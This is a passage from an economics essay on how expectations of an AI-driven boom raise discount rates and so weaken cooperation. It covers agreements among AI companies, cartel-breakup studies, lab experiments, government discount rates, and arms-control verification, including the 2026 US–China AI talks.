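If the managers of an AI company expect growth of 30 percent while its investors expect 2 percent, the managers' Ramsey rate is 46 percent and the investors' is 4 percent. Gormsen and Huber set out the textbook argument for using the investors' rate. The cost of capital is what shareholders could earn elsewhere at the same risk, so any project that earns more raises the firm's market value, whatever the managers believe about the economy.

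Managers who want money sooner can also borrow it, which is safer than cheating because it doesn't endanger any agreement. Suppose a founder who discounts at 46 percent can borrow $100 at 5 percent. The $105 repayment next year is worth only about $66 to the founder today, so the loan is very attractive. But lenders limit how much they will lend against shares in a single company, and a founder who sells the shares instead may lose control of the company.

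The managers' optimism also raises the value they place on cooperation. If they expect the profits from cooperation to grow by 30 percent a year and discount them at the investors' 4 percent, the effective rate is k = 4 − 30 = −26 percent while the boom lasts, which gives them a very strong reason to protect the agreement. If investors came to share their view, the discount rate would rise to 46 percent and k to 16 percent. A boom that only insiders expect could therefore make cooperation between AI companies easier, but cooperation would become harder once investors expected the boom too.

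This depends on managers caring about the firm's long-run profits. Managers who care mostly about today's share price have to use investors' discount rate and their growth forecast. Obara and Zincenko (2017), in *Collusion and heterogeneity of firms*, list several reasons why managers may be even more short-sighted. Their pay may depend on the current share price, investors with short horizons may replace them if it falls, and some may choose projects with quick results to prove their ability. These pressures can exist even when nobody expects a boom.

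### Debt and outside funding

A firm that may not survive the year has little to fear from a price war next year. Its weakness raises the ending risk, h. With ordinary growth, an h of 30 percent a year raises k from 4 to 34 percent and cuts the longest lag that two rivals with a threshold of 0.5 can tolerate from 17 years to two.

*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) describes other ways weakness can undermine a cartel. An indebted firm has fixed payments to make, so it needs cash soon and is less free to wait for larger profits. Its stronger rivals may also stop cooperating, because they can't rely on a partner that is about to leave the market and a price war might drive it out sooner.

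An expected boom could create this kind of weakness by raising interest rates. Suppose a company owes $1 billion and has $80 million a year available to pay interest. At a real rate of 4 percent, it owes $40 million a year in interest and has twice what it needs. Once it has to refinance the debt at 16 percent, it owes $160 million a year and can pay only half. If its income grew at 10 percent a year along with the economy, it would need about seven years to cover the interest. A company with little debt, or with long-term debt at a fixed rate, would not have this problem.

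The leading AI companies run at a loss and depend on new money from investors. As long as investors expect large profits later, such a company can plan far ahead. If they lose confidence, it may plan only as far ahead as its cash will last. An agreement could then be more likely to break after a predicted boom fails to arrive than while companies still expected it.

### Rivals with different discount factors

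Firms in the same market may have quite different discount factors, because their finances and their beliefs about AI can differ. In the earlier example with a two-year response lag, a firm that expected 2 percent growth had a discount factor of 0.92, while a rival that expected 30 percent had one of 0.40. The rival would cheat if the two split the market equally, but firms don't have to split a market equally.

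Obara and Zincenko study n firms that sell the same product at the same constant cost and can divide their sales however they like. They prove that the firms can sustain a high price if and only if their average discount factor exceeds (n − 1)/n. If the average is below that, the price equals cost in every round of every equilibrium.

A simple case with fixed shares shows why the average matters. Let firm i have a share sᵢ of the market and a discount factor δᵢ. Keeping the price high is worth sᵢ/(1 − δᵢ) times one round's total profit, and undercutting everyone is worth the whole of one round's profit. The firm therefore needs a share of at least

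sᵢ ≥ 1 − δᵢ.

The shares add up to 1, so every firm can have the share it needs only if the terms 1 − δᵢ sum to at most 1. This means the average discount factor must be at least (n − 1)/n. Obara and Zincenko's proof also covers shares that change over time.

In the example, the firm that expects 30 percent growth needs at least 60 percent of the market, and the other needs about 8 percent. Their average discount factor is 0.66, so they can cooperate after all. Disagreement helps a little here, because if both expected 16 percent growth, the midpoint of their forecasts, both would have a discount factor of only 0.61.

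The same test shows how many firms in a larger group can expect a boom while the group still holds its price. With a one-year lag, a firm that expects 2 percent growth has a discount factor of 0.96, and one that expects 30 percent has 0.63. Four firms need an average of 0.75, so they can hold their price if two of them expect the boom but not if three do. Ten firms need an average of 0.9, so only one of them can expect it.

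The best arrangement for the firms changes over time. In *Collusive Price Leadership Among Firms with Different Discount Factors*, Liu (2024) derives an arrangement in which less patient firms start with the largest market share and gradually give it up to more patient ones. Obara and Zincenko find that the most patient and the most impatient firm tend to dominate the market in the long run. The patient firm can wait for its sales, while the impatient one always needs a large share to keep it from cheating.

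If impatient firms get a larger share, a firm could claim to expect a boom in order to get one. *Faking Patience with Tacit Collusion* (Parilina and Tampieri, 2022) models a two-firm market in which discount factors are private information. Rivals who can't talk openly would also struggle to agree on unequal shares, and most countries prohibit competitors from negotiating them.

An agreement to slow AI development might offer other concessions, such as a larger allowance of computing power for the company that expects the most from AI. That could keep the company in the agreement, but it would also give the most computing power to the company most tempted to race. If the extra computing power increased what that company could gain by cheating, the concession might defeat its purpose.

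### Two studies of cartel breakups

Economists have tested directly whether cartels break up when their members become impatient. Levenstein and Suslow first studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. These cartels lasted 8.1 years on average. Levenstein and Suslow separated "death by antitrust", in which the authorities acted without a member's voluntary confession, from "natural death", which covers cheating, competition from outsiders and voluntary applications for amnesty.

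Counting cartels that end in an amnesty application as natural deaths makes sense because confessing can be a way to cheat the other members. The chemical company Rhône-Poulenc, already in trouble over a vitamin cartel, reported its methionine cartel to the authorities after a large outside producer had undermined the agreed price. It did not report its methylglucamine cartel, whose two members controlled the entire world market.

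Levenstein and Suslow measured patience by the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills, which ranged from 1 to 14 percent before adjusting for inflation, and by whether the cartel's weakest member earned enough to pay the interest on its debts. When that member didn't earn enough, the cartel's yearly risk of natural death was 3.4 times as high. Each extra percentage point on the Treasury bill rate lowered the estimated risk by 4 percent, which was statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

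Neither estimate is precise. Judging by the test statistics, the true multiple for a weak member could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.2 to 10. A member was this weak in only about 4 percent of the observations, and the regression included only 29 natural deaths. The multiple for each percentage point of interest could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.3, so market rates could still matter a lot.

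How the cartels organized themselves also mattered. Some agreed in advance that a member who sold more than its share would compensate the others, usually by buying their goods. Those cartels had about a sixth of the natural-death risk of the rest. Cartels whose members retaliated against a cheater had about 3.5 times the risk. In the grim trigger model, by contrast, an effective threat never has to be carried out. Real cartels seem to last by preventing disputes, and those that have to punish are often already failing.

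For a second study, *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (2015), Levenstein and Suslow collected data on 524 cartels that the US Department of Justice prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. They left out 195 bid-rigging cases, whose dates are often unclear, and others with missing information. The remaining 247 cartels lasted 5.6 years and had nearly five members on average. This time they used a real interest rate, the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds minus the previous year's inflation.

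Each extra percentage point on the real interest rate raised the yearly risk of a cartel breaking up by 8 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 to 15 percent. The rate ranged from −2.5 to 9.3 percent, and a rise across that full range would make breakups about 2.5 times as frequent. Neither the business cycle nor the stronger amnesty policy of 1993 had a significant effect on breakups, and higher rates did not significantly change how often new cartels formed.

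Financial weakness had no significant effect in this study, but the measure was much cruder. Most of the firms were privately held, and Levenstein and Suslow had to use data on listed firms in the same industry, so the result gives little reason to doubt the finding for international cartels. The two findings on interest rates don't conflict, since an increase of 8 percent per point is well within the range the first study allows.

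The interest-rate effect is surprisingly large, because five firms with a one-year lag have a threshold of 0.8 and should tolerate a discount rate of 22 percent, far above any in the data. The risk of a cartel ending may explain this. About 18 percent of the cartels in the sample ended each year. If members expected that risk, they would reach their threshold at a real rate of only about 4.6 percent, and ordinary changes in interest rates could matter. This explanation is rough, because cheating caused some of those endings.

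Prosecution may also explain the link between high interest rates and cartel breakups. Real rates were unusually high in the 1980s, when the Justice Department was breaking up many local cartels, and the paper acknowledges that waves of prosecution determined many of the breakup dates. The 247 cartels also shared the same national interest rate each year, so the 1,392 yearly observations contain fewer than 60 different rates. That makes it hard to separate the effect of interest rates from that of anything else that changed over the decades.

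Both studies include only convicted cartels. Cartels that collapsed within months because their members were impatient were probably never prosecuted, and their absence would make impatience look less harmful to cartels than it is. Very stable cartels that nobody discovered are also missing, so the direction of the overall bias is uncertain.

### Laboratory experiments

Experimenters can't make their subjects expect to be ten times as rich, so they usually tell them the probability that the game will continue for another round. A lower probability gives future payoffs less weight, just as a higher ending risk h does. Dal Bó found in 2005 that this probability affects cooperation, and Dal Bó and Fréchette found in 2011 that players are more likely to learn to cooperate when both the probability of another round and the gain from cooperation are large, as Levenstein and Suslow report.

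In games between people, a player may cheat from impatience or from fear that the other will cheat first. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, removed that fear by having subjects play against a computer. They told subjects that it would follow the grim trigger and explained the strategy. Subjects earned 75 points for mutual cooperation, 120 for cheating while the computer cooperated, and 30 for mutual cheating, so the threshold was again 0.5.

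The table gives the share of subjects who cooperated in the first round.

| Group | Chance of another round | Cooperated in first round |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.1 | 10% |
| Students | 0.7 | 76% |
| Online workers | 0.1 | 26% |
| Online workers | 0.7 | 74% |
| Second group of students | 0.1 | 15% |
| Second group of students | 0.85 | 78% |

The subjects clearly took future rounds into account, but only 1 to 3 percent of each group made the theoretically best choice every time. Even against an opponent they could predict perfectly, a quarter cheated in the first round when cooperation would have paid more. According to Duffy and colleagues' comparison with Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2018 survey, cooperation also changed much more with the chance of another round than it does in experiments between people. Uncertainty about what a human rival will do seems to weaken the effect of patience.

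Many subjects who began by cooperating later cheated in a round they guessed would be the last, even though the chance of another round never changed. They did this more often as they gained experience. Rivals who think they can guess when an AI race will end might make the same mistake and abandon an agreement that still benefits them.

Higher curvature lowered the threshold in the earlier examples, where players consumed their payoffs in each round. Duffy and colleagues calculate that it raises the threshold in this experiment, because cooperating is a gamble on the game continuing, while cheating pays more immediately. They estimate that cheating would be worthwhile at a continuation chance of 0.67 only if curvature were above 1.1, which they consider implausible for their subjects.

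Another experiment tested whether patience matters once players are above the threshold. Bruttel (2009), in *The critical discount factor as a measure for cartel stability?*, had 82 students play in pairs as rival firms that took turns setting a price. Each pair played 50 rounds and received its earnings at the end, so the discount factor was effectively 1. The threshold was 0.58 in one version. In the other, a firm that charged more than its rival still earned something, which softened punishment and raised the threshold to 0.78.

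In theory the two versions should have been equally stable, but pairs broke off established cooperation more often with the higher threshold. Over the first 33 rounds, they did so 1.5 times on average, compared with 0.68 times with the lower one. Bruttel thought boredom had begun to distort play after that, but the difference held over all 50 rounds. Periods of cooperation were also shorter with the higher threshold, at 8.7 rounds against 11.5, but that difference could easily be chance.

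Bruttel's result suggests that a boom could weaken cooperation well before it makes cheating worthwhile, since faster growth shrinks the same margin by lowering patience rather than raising the threshold. The damage may be modest, though, because pairs with the higher threshold also returned to cooperation sooner after a price war, and average prices in the two versions of the experiment were close.

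### Applying the evidence to rates of 16 and 46 percent

If the effect in the US cartel study stayed equally strong at higher rates, cartels would break up 2.5 times as often at a rate of 16 percent as at 4 percent (confidence interval about 1.1 to 5.3). The average cartel would last about two years instead of five. This is a moderate extrapolation, because 16 percent is about 7 percentage points above the highest rate in the data.

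For 46 percent, the same calculation gives 25 times as many breakups, but the interval, from 1.5 to about 350, is too wide to be useful. The pattern would probably change long before that point anyway, because cartels with many members would disappear, leaving only those with few members and quick responses.

Laboratory experiments test these levels of patience more directly. A continuation chance of 0.85 corresponds to a rate of 16 percent with a one-year lag, and 0.7 corresponds to 36 percent. Nearly the same share of subjects cooperated at both chances, although each was tested on a different group. A rate of 46 percent corresponds to 0.63, still above the threshold of 0.5. If firms behaved like these subjects, most pairs of rivals that trusted each other could start cooperating even during explosive growth.

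But a game that may stop in the next minute is a poor model of a boom. The subjects played for small sums and had no reason to think that later points would be worth less to them because they would be richer. Bruttel mentions a 1993 experiment by Feinberg and Husted that instead changed how much future profits were worth, and it too found more collusion when they were worth more. But because the experimenter announced the discount, even that experiment can't show whether people would apply one themselves when they expect to become rich.

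The cartel estimates also need adjusting if profits grow during the boom. If profits keep pace with consumption, 10 percent growth raises the effective rate, k, only from 2 to 6 percent. That 4-point increase is well within the range Levenstein and Suslow observed, and by their estimate it would make breakups about 36 percent more frequent. At 30 percent growth, k would be 16 percent and breakups would be nearly three times as frequent as in ordinary times. Natural breakups of international cartels were 3.4 times as frequent when a member couldn't pay its interest, even without a boom.

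## How states weigh the future

Governments use the Ramsey rule openly when they decide which public projects, such as flood barriers, are worth their cost. In February 2026 the British discount rate was still 3.5 percent a year after inflation, according to HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*. (The Green Book is the British government's manual for appraising projects.)

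### The British formula at 30 percent growth

Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent study for the Treasury, split that rate into its parts:

r = ρ + ηg + L = 0.5 + 1 × 2 + 1 = 3.5 percent.

The last term, L, allows for catastrophes. Like the ending risk (h), it covers the chance that the benefits never arrive, but the guidance never specified how much of L came from extinction, ordinary deaths or projects becoming obsolete. Growth accounts for 2 of the 3.5 percentage points, which is the average growth of British consumption per person between 1949 and 1999. Freeman and Groom consider this figure out of date.

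They recommended lowering growth to 1.5 percent, raising curvature (η) to 1.25 and subtracting half a point for the risk of rare economic disasters. This gives 0.5 + 1.25 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.875 percent, which they rounded to 2 percent after comparing it with bond yields, a survey and other countries' guidance. They then added 1 point because most projects pay off best when the economy is doing well and people need the benefits least. The government adopted the resulting headline rate of 3 percent in its autumn Budget (University of York, 2026).

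The table puts faster growth into both formulas and compounds once a year, as the Treasury does.

| Growth (g) | Old formula | Recommended formula | £100 due in ten years, old | £100 due in ten years, recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.5% | 3.5% | £71 | £71 |
| 10% | 11.5% | 13.5% | £34 | £28 |
| 30% | 31.5% | 38.5% | £6 | £4 |

The formulas give the same discount rate at 2 percent growth. Above that, the recommended formula gives a higher rate because its curvature is higher, so the parameters that lower the rate today would raise it in a boom. At a discount rate of 38.5 percent, two rivals with a threshold of 0.5 could tolerate a response lag of about two years.

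The Treasury would probably not apply the formula so mechanically. Freeman and Groom warn against taking the Ramsey rule literally, and they think standard rates are unsuitable for the largest "transformational" projects, which may change the economy's growth rate. They want officials to analyse directly how these projects affect welfare. A treaty that slowed AI development would be a clear example of such a project.

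Official discount rates also change slowly. The government has promised to review them every five years, and Freeman and Groom would hold the review earlier if growth forecasts changed materially. Without an early review, consumption growing at 30 percent a year could increase 4.5-fold before anyone revised the rate.

### American rates

The United States mostly takes its official discount rates from markets. Cordes (2026) contrasts this approach with the Ramsey rule in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) revoked its 2023 guidance on public investment and restored the 1992 version (*Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, 2025). The restored document, *Guidelines and Discount Rates for Benefit-Cost Analysis of Federal Programs* (1992), sets a base rate of 7 percent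 after inflation, roughly what an average private investment earned before tax at the time.

Executive Order 14192 similarly reversed regulatory guidance on discounting, revoking the 2023 version and reinstating the 2003 one (EDGI, *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*). Agencies must now use discount rates of both 3 and 7 percent (OIRA, *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192*). The 3 percent rate comes from the return on long-term government debt, which averaged about that much after inflation in the thirty years before 2003 (White House Council of Economic Advisers, 2017).

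None of these rates contains an explicit growth term. An expected boom would change them only if it moved market returns and officials then updated their guidance. Even the rates that OMB revises every year can fall behind market yields. In March, OMB (2026) set a real rate of 1.6 percent for ten-year cost comparisons, but the yield on ten-year inflation-protected bonds had reached 2.95 percent by early December.

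### Why official rates may not govern security policy

Governments don't normally run a cost-benefit analysis before deciding whether to break a treaty. Even when officials formally analyse weapons, they often avoid putting a monetary value on the benefits. OMB gives competing defence systems as a typical case for cost-effectiveness analysis, in which agencies look for the cheapest way to achieve a given result. The agencies discount the costs at the Treasury's borrowing rate and don't have to decide what national security will be worth in ten years.

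The British guidance that Freeman and Groom reviewed also leaves the growth term, ηg, out of its discount rate for health, which is only 1.5 percent as a result. Freeman and Groom would instead convert health into money, let its price rise with income and discount it like any other benefit. If that price rises by 2 percent a year, the two methods give nearly the same answer. States could treat national survival the same way, for the reasons that applied to individual lives.

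They also recommend a discount rate of 1.5 percent for projects that protect society from pandemics, war or major terrorist attacks. Such projects bring their benefits when people are poor and an extra pound is worth a lot. The same is true of an arms agreement that prevents a war. Average growth is a poor guide to the agreement's value, because the war it prevents might also have ended that growth.

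Governments may still be impatient about security, because the presidents and ministers who decide whether to keep an agreement may care most about what happens while they are in office.

### Leaders' horizons

Suppose a president faces an election every four years and has an even chance of losing each one. The ending risk averages about 17 percent a year, which raises the effective discount rate (k) by as much as 12 extra percentage points of growth would. In an economy growing at 2 percent, this risk cuts the longest lag two rivals can tolerate from 17 years to a little over three years.

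A fixed last day in office can matter even more. For a leader who ignores everything after that day, the table shows the share of a steady stream's value that falls after a one-year lag. Cooperation again requires a share of at least 0.5.

| Years left in office | Share at 2% growth | Share at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Eight | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Four | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Two | 0.49 | 0.39 |

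A leader with two years left in office falls just short of the threshold in an ordinary economy, while one with eight years left would pass it even during explosive growth. The table's assumptions favor cooperation, because they leave out the fact that cooperation can unravel when a leader's last day is known.

Leaders usually care about what happens to their party, their reputation and their country after they leave office. Officials who stay on can also make a policy harder to reverse. If leaders ignored everything after leaving office, no president would negotiate a treaty whose benefits came mostly later.

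Research on elections suggests that short horizons affect foreign policy. *Democratic Peace and Electoral Accountability* (Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi, 2014) covers conflicts between 1816 and 2001 and finds that democracies whose leaders could not run again were as prone to conflict as autocracies. This may have little to do with patience, because a leader who can't run again also has less reason to fear the voters.

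An approaching election can hurt cooperation as well. Conconi, Facchini and Zanardi (2014), in *Policymakers' Horizon and Trade Reforms*, found that US senators, who serve six-year terms, were more likely to support freer trade than House members, who serve two-year terms. The difference disappeared for senators in the last two years of their terms. Voters seem to punish recent votes more than old ones, so senators become more protectionist as an election approaches.

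A change of leader does not always end an agreement. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, 2009) found that autocracies were more likely to break alliances after a new leader came to power with different supporters, while such changes made little difference in democracies. An autocrat may therefore plan further ahead than a president and still be a less reliable partner if nobody knows who will come next.

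Foreign governments can also punish the specific leader who cheated. In *Punishing the Prince* (2008), McGillivray and Smith analyse strategies in which a state stops cooperating with that leader but resumes with a successor. Voters then have a reason to remove a leader who breaks agreements. The prospect of losing office usually shortens a leader's horizon, but here it is also part of the penalty for cheating.

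### States that want to stay ahead

Some states may care less about becoming rich than about staying ahead of a rival. In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), the political scientist Joseph Grieco described such a state with the utility function

U = V − s(W − V),

where V is the state's own payoff, W is its rival's and s measures how much it minds the gap. (Grieco writes k for s.)

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this leaves R and P unchanged because both players get the same. A cheater, though, now enjoys being 5 ahead, so T becomes 5 + 5s. The threshold is

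δ* = (2 + 5s)/(4 + 5s).

The minimum discount factor needed to sustain cooperation rises with s, the weight a state puts on the gap between its own payoff and the other state's. It is 0.5 when s is zero, 0.69 when s is 0.5, and 0.78 when s is 1. Unequal agreements are harder to sustain. If a deal gives one state 4 and the other 2, and s is 0.5, the second state values the deal at 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is no better than mutual cheating.

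Abundance does not solve this problem, because a state that wants half of the world's military power will still want half after the economy has quadrupled.

But the growth discount may not apply to such a state. If an extra percentage point of world power matters as much in a rich world as in a poor one, the term ηg drops out and the discount rate is only ρ + h. With a pure time preference (ρ) of 1 percent and no ending risk (h), two states with a threshold of 0.78 could tolerate a lag of 25 years, whatever the growth rate. This kind of rivalry makes cooperation harder to begin with, but an expected boom wouldn't make the rivals less patient.

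Duncan Snidal argued in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that concerns about relative gains matter much less when there are more than two states. Suppose each state cares only about its lead over the average of all the others, and bystanders always get 1. With two states, mutual cooperation and mutual cheating both leave a lead of zero, so they gain nothing by cooperating. With one bystander, two cooperating states each get 3 and lead the average by 1, and the threshold for cooperation is 0.78. With nine bystanders, the threshold is 0.56, close to the value for states that don't compare themselves with anyone.

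This is less reassuring for AI, where the United States and China are far ahead of most other countries. If each worries mainly about the other, the presence of many other countries hardly matters.

Robert Powell questioned whether states must want relative power for its own sake. In his model in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), states care only about their own final payoffs, but one state can use a lead gained now to attack the other later. Both can accept unequal gains if fighting would do enough damage that neither would benefit from attacking. If fighting would do little damage, cooperation that would give one state a useful lead breaks down.

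Powell's account suggests that cooperation depends on what a lead in AI would allow a country to do. If the lead brings higher profits for a year, the situation resembles the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. But if it lets one country disarm the other, it might never be reversed, and the cheater would keep collecting the temptation payoff, T. The threat of punishment could not deter cheating in that case, however much the countries valued the future, because the punishment would never begin.

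### Patience and hard bargaining

Greater patience can also delay an agreement. James Fearon showed this in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), where states must agree on terms before they can start to cooperate. A long shadow of the future makes the agreement easier to enforce, but it also gives each side more reason to hold out for a better deal, because both will live with the terms for longer.

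In a simple version of this contest, two states can choose between two treaties. Each treaty pays the state it favours 3 a year and the other 2, and until one of them gives in, both get nothing. A state that gives in now receives 2 a year forever, worth 2/r. Waiting costs it 2 a year, but if the rival gives in, it gains an extra 1 a year forever, worth 1/r. If λ is the yearly rate at which the rival gives in, the state is indifferent between waiting and giving in when

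2 = λ × (1/r), so λ = 2r.

In the equilibrium where both states hold out for an uncertain time, each gives in at a rate of 2r per year. Their combined rate is therefore 4r, and the average delay before one gives in is 1/(4r) years.

| Growth | Discount rate (r) | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 6.3 years |
| 10% | 16% | 1.6 years |
| 30% | 46% | 6.5 months |

An expected boom would make these states settle much sooner, provided the treaty's benefits are ordinary money that doesn't grow with the economy. The states gain nothing from settling sooner, as they value it, because at any discount rate each expects four-fifths of what it would get, on average, if a coin toss settled the terms at once. Everyone else could gain, because a six-month delay is far safer than a six-year one if an unrestrained race carries a yearly risk of disaster.

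The same discount rate then makes the treaty harder to keep. If the states have a threshold of 0.5 and know they can't detect cheating within a year and a half, they have little reason to bargain over the terms.

### Patience and preventive war

Fearon described another danger of patience in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). A state that expects to become weaker may attack while it can still win. Its rival could promise generous treatment later to avoid the war, but it will have no reason to keep that promise once it is stronger. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traces several kinds of war to the same problem. When power shifts quickly, the rising state may be unable to give enough today to make up for what the declining state will lose.

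To see how patience matters, suppose two states divide something worth 1 a year. The declining state would win a war with probability p this year, but with a lower probability q from next year on. War settles the division for good and costs each side c a year. Fighting now is therefore worth

(p − c)/(1 − δ)

to the declining state.

If it waits, the most it can get this year is everything, or 1. From next year the rising state can secure 1 − q − c a year by fighting, so it will leave its rival at most q + c. Waiting is worth at most

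1 + δ(q + c)/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both expressions by 1 − δ and rearranging, the declining state attacks if

δ > (1 − p + c)/(1 − q − c).

If p is 0.6, q is 0.3 and c is 0.05, the threshold for δ is 0.45/0.65, or about 0.69. War breaks out when δ is above this threshold, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma cooperation breaks down when δ is below a threshold. The table gives each option's value as an equivalent constant yearly payoff.

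| Growth | δ | Attack now | Wait, with the best possible offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.38 | War |
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.45 | War |
| 30% | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.59 | Peace possible |

The rival's temptation to attack disappears at about 24 percent growth. The rising state can offer its rival the whole prize for a year, and an impatient rival values that year enough to accept a weak position afterwards.

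This peaceful effect depends on the prize being a constant sum of money. If the prize grows with the economy, then at 30 percent growth k is 16 percent, δ is 0.85, and the declining state attacks. If the states are fighting over independence, growth doesn't reduce the weight of the future at all.

AI could also make the shift in power larger. If the declining state expects its chance of winning to fall to 0.1 instead of 0.3, the critical discount factor drops to 0.53, and the state attacks even with δ at 0.63. An expected boom could make war more likely by enlarging the shift in power, even though it also makes both states less patient. Slowing AI development might help, because a gradual shift gives the rising state more years to compensate its rival.

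Some historical evidence supports the idea that impatience can keep the peace between rising and declining powers. In *Over the Horizon* (2017), the political scientist David Edelstein argues that established powers often cooperate with rising ones because the gains are immediate and the danger is distant and uncertain. He studies only a few great-power rivalries, and in these it is hard to separate a leader's focus on the near future from uncertainty about the rival's intentions.

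### How long arms control violations go unanswered

If governments discount like investors, two rivals with constant stakes, a threshold of 0.5 and a three-year lag between violation and response stop cooperating once growth reaches about 15 percent. Arms control violations have sometimes gone unanswered for much longer than three years.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Russia began flight tests of a banned cruise missile as early as 2008, according to American officials quoted in The New York Times' *U.S. Says Russia Tested Missile, Despite Treaty* (2014). The United States first raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and accused it publicly in 2014. In December 2017, the United States announced sanctions on Russian companies and research on a missile of its own. It left the treaty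 in August 2019.

The next table gives the growth rate that would break cooperation between two rivals if punishment began at each of these points.

| Response to the 2008 tests | Lag | Constant stakes | Stakes that grow with the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private complaint, 2013 | 5 years | 8.6% | 26% |
| Sanctions and research, 2017 | 9 years | 4.5% | 13% |
| Withdrawal, 2019 | 11 years | 3.5% | 11% |

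If the punishment for cheating is withdrawal, growth only slightly above normal would have made cheating attractive. Most of the delay came after the United States had noticed the missile. Better satellites alone would not have eliminated that delay, because the American government also had to decide what to do.

These lags overstate the problem in one respect, because the calculation assumes that a cheater profits from the first day, and a missile still being tested has little military use. American officials reported in early 2017 that Russia had deployed the missile, so the sanctions came within about a year of when it became useful.

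A large radar that the Soviet Union began building near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, in the late 1970s shows the difference even more clearly. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outward, and this one was far inland. The United States found the site by satellite in 1983, but the Soviet government did not admit the violation until 1989. Since the radar never went into operation, the Soviet Union broke the treaty for about a decade without getting the military benefit.

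Secret AI development might give a state an advantage sooner than secretly building a radar, which is of no use until it is finished. A new model can be useful as soon as its training ends, and it can help its developers build the next one. If a forbidden training programme went undiscovered for three years, the state running it could therefore gain a real advantage from several generations of models.

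### The US–China talks of 2026

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account, called for AI to remain "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

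US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that commitment, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

Without a text, the two governments could disagree about what counts as a breach. "Human involvement" could mean studying each target for an hour or approving a hundred with one click. Outsiders would also struggle to tell the difference. Satellites and radar can detect a missile test, but a software update that removes a human approval step does not change how a drone looks from above. The other side would probably learn of it from a spy, a defector, captured equipment or an accident.

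The incident channel could shorten the response lag after an accident that both sides can see. It would help less with a breach that one side wants to hide, because it would depend on that side to report the breach. Limits on computing power would be easier to check, since large data centres are visible from space and use a lot of electricity. Inspectors would still need to know what the machines were doing.

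The leaders' time horizons also differ. China abolished its presidential term limit in 2018, so Xi faces no fixed end date, while Trump's term ends in January 2029. If either country had broken the understanding in the month it was announced and hidden the breach for three years, Trump's successor would be in office when it was discovered.
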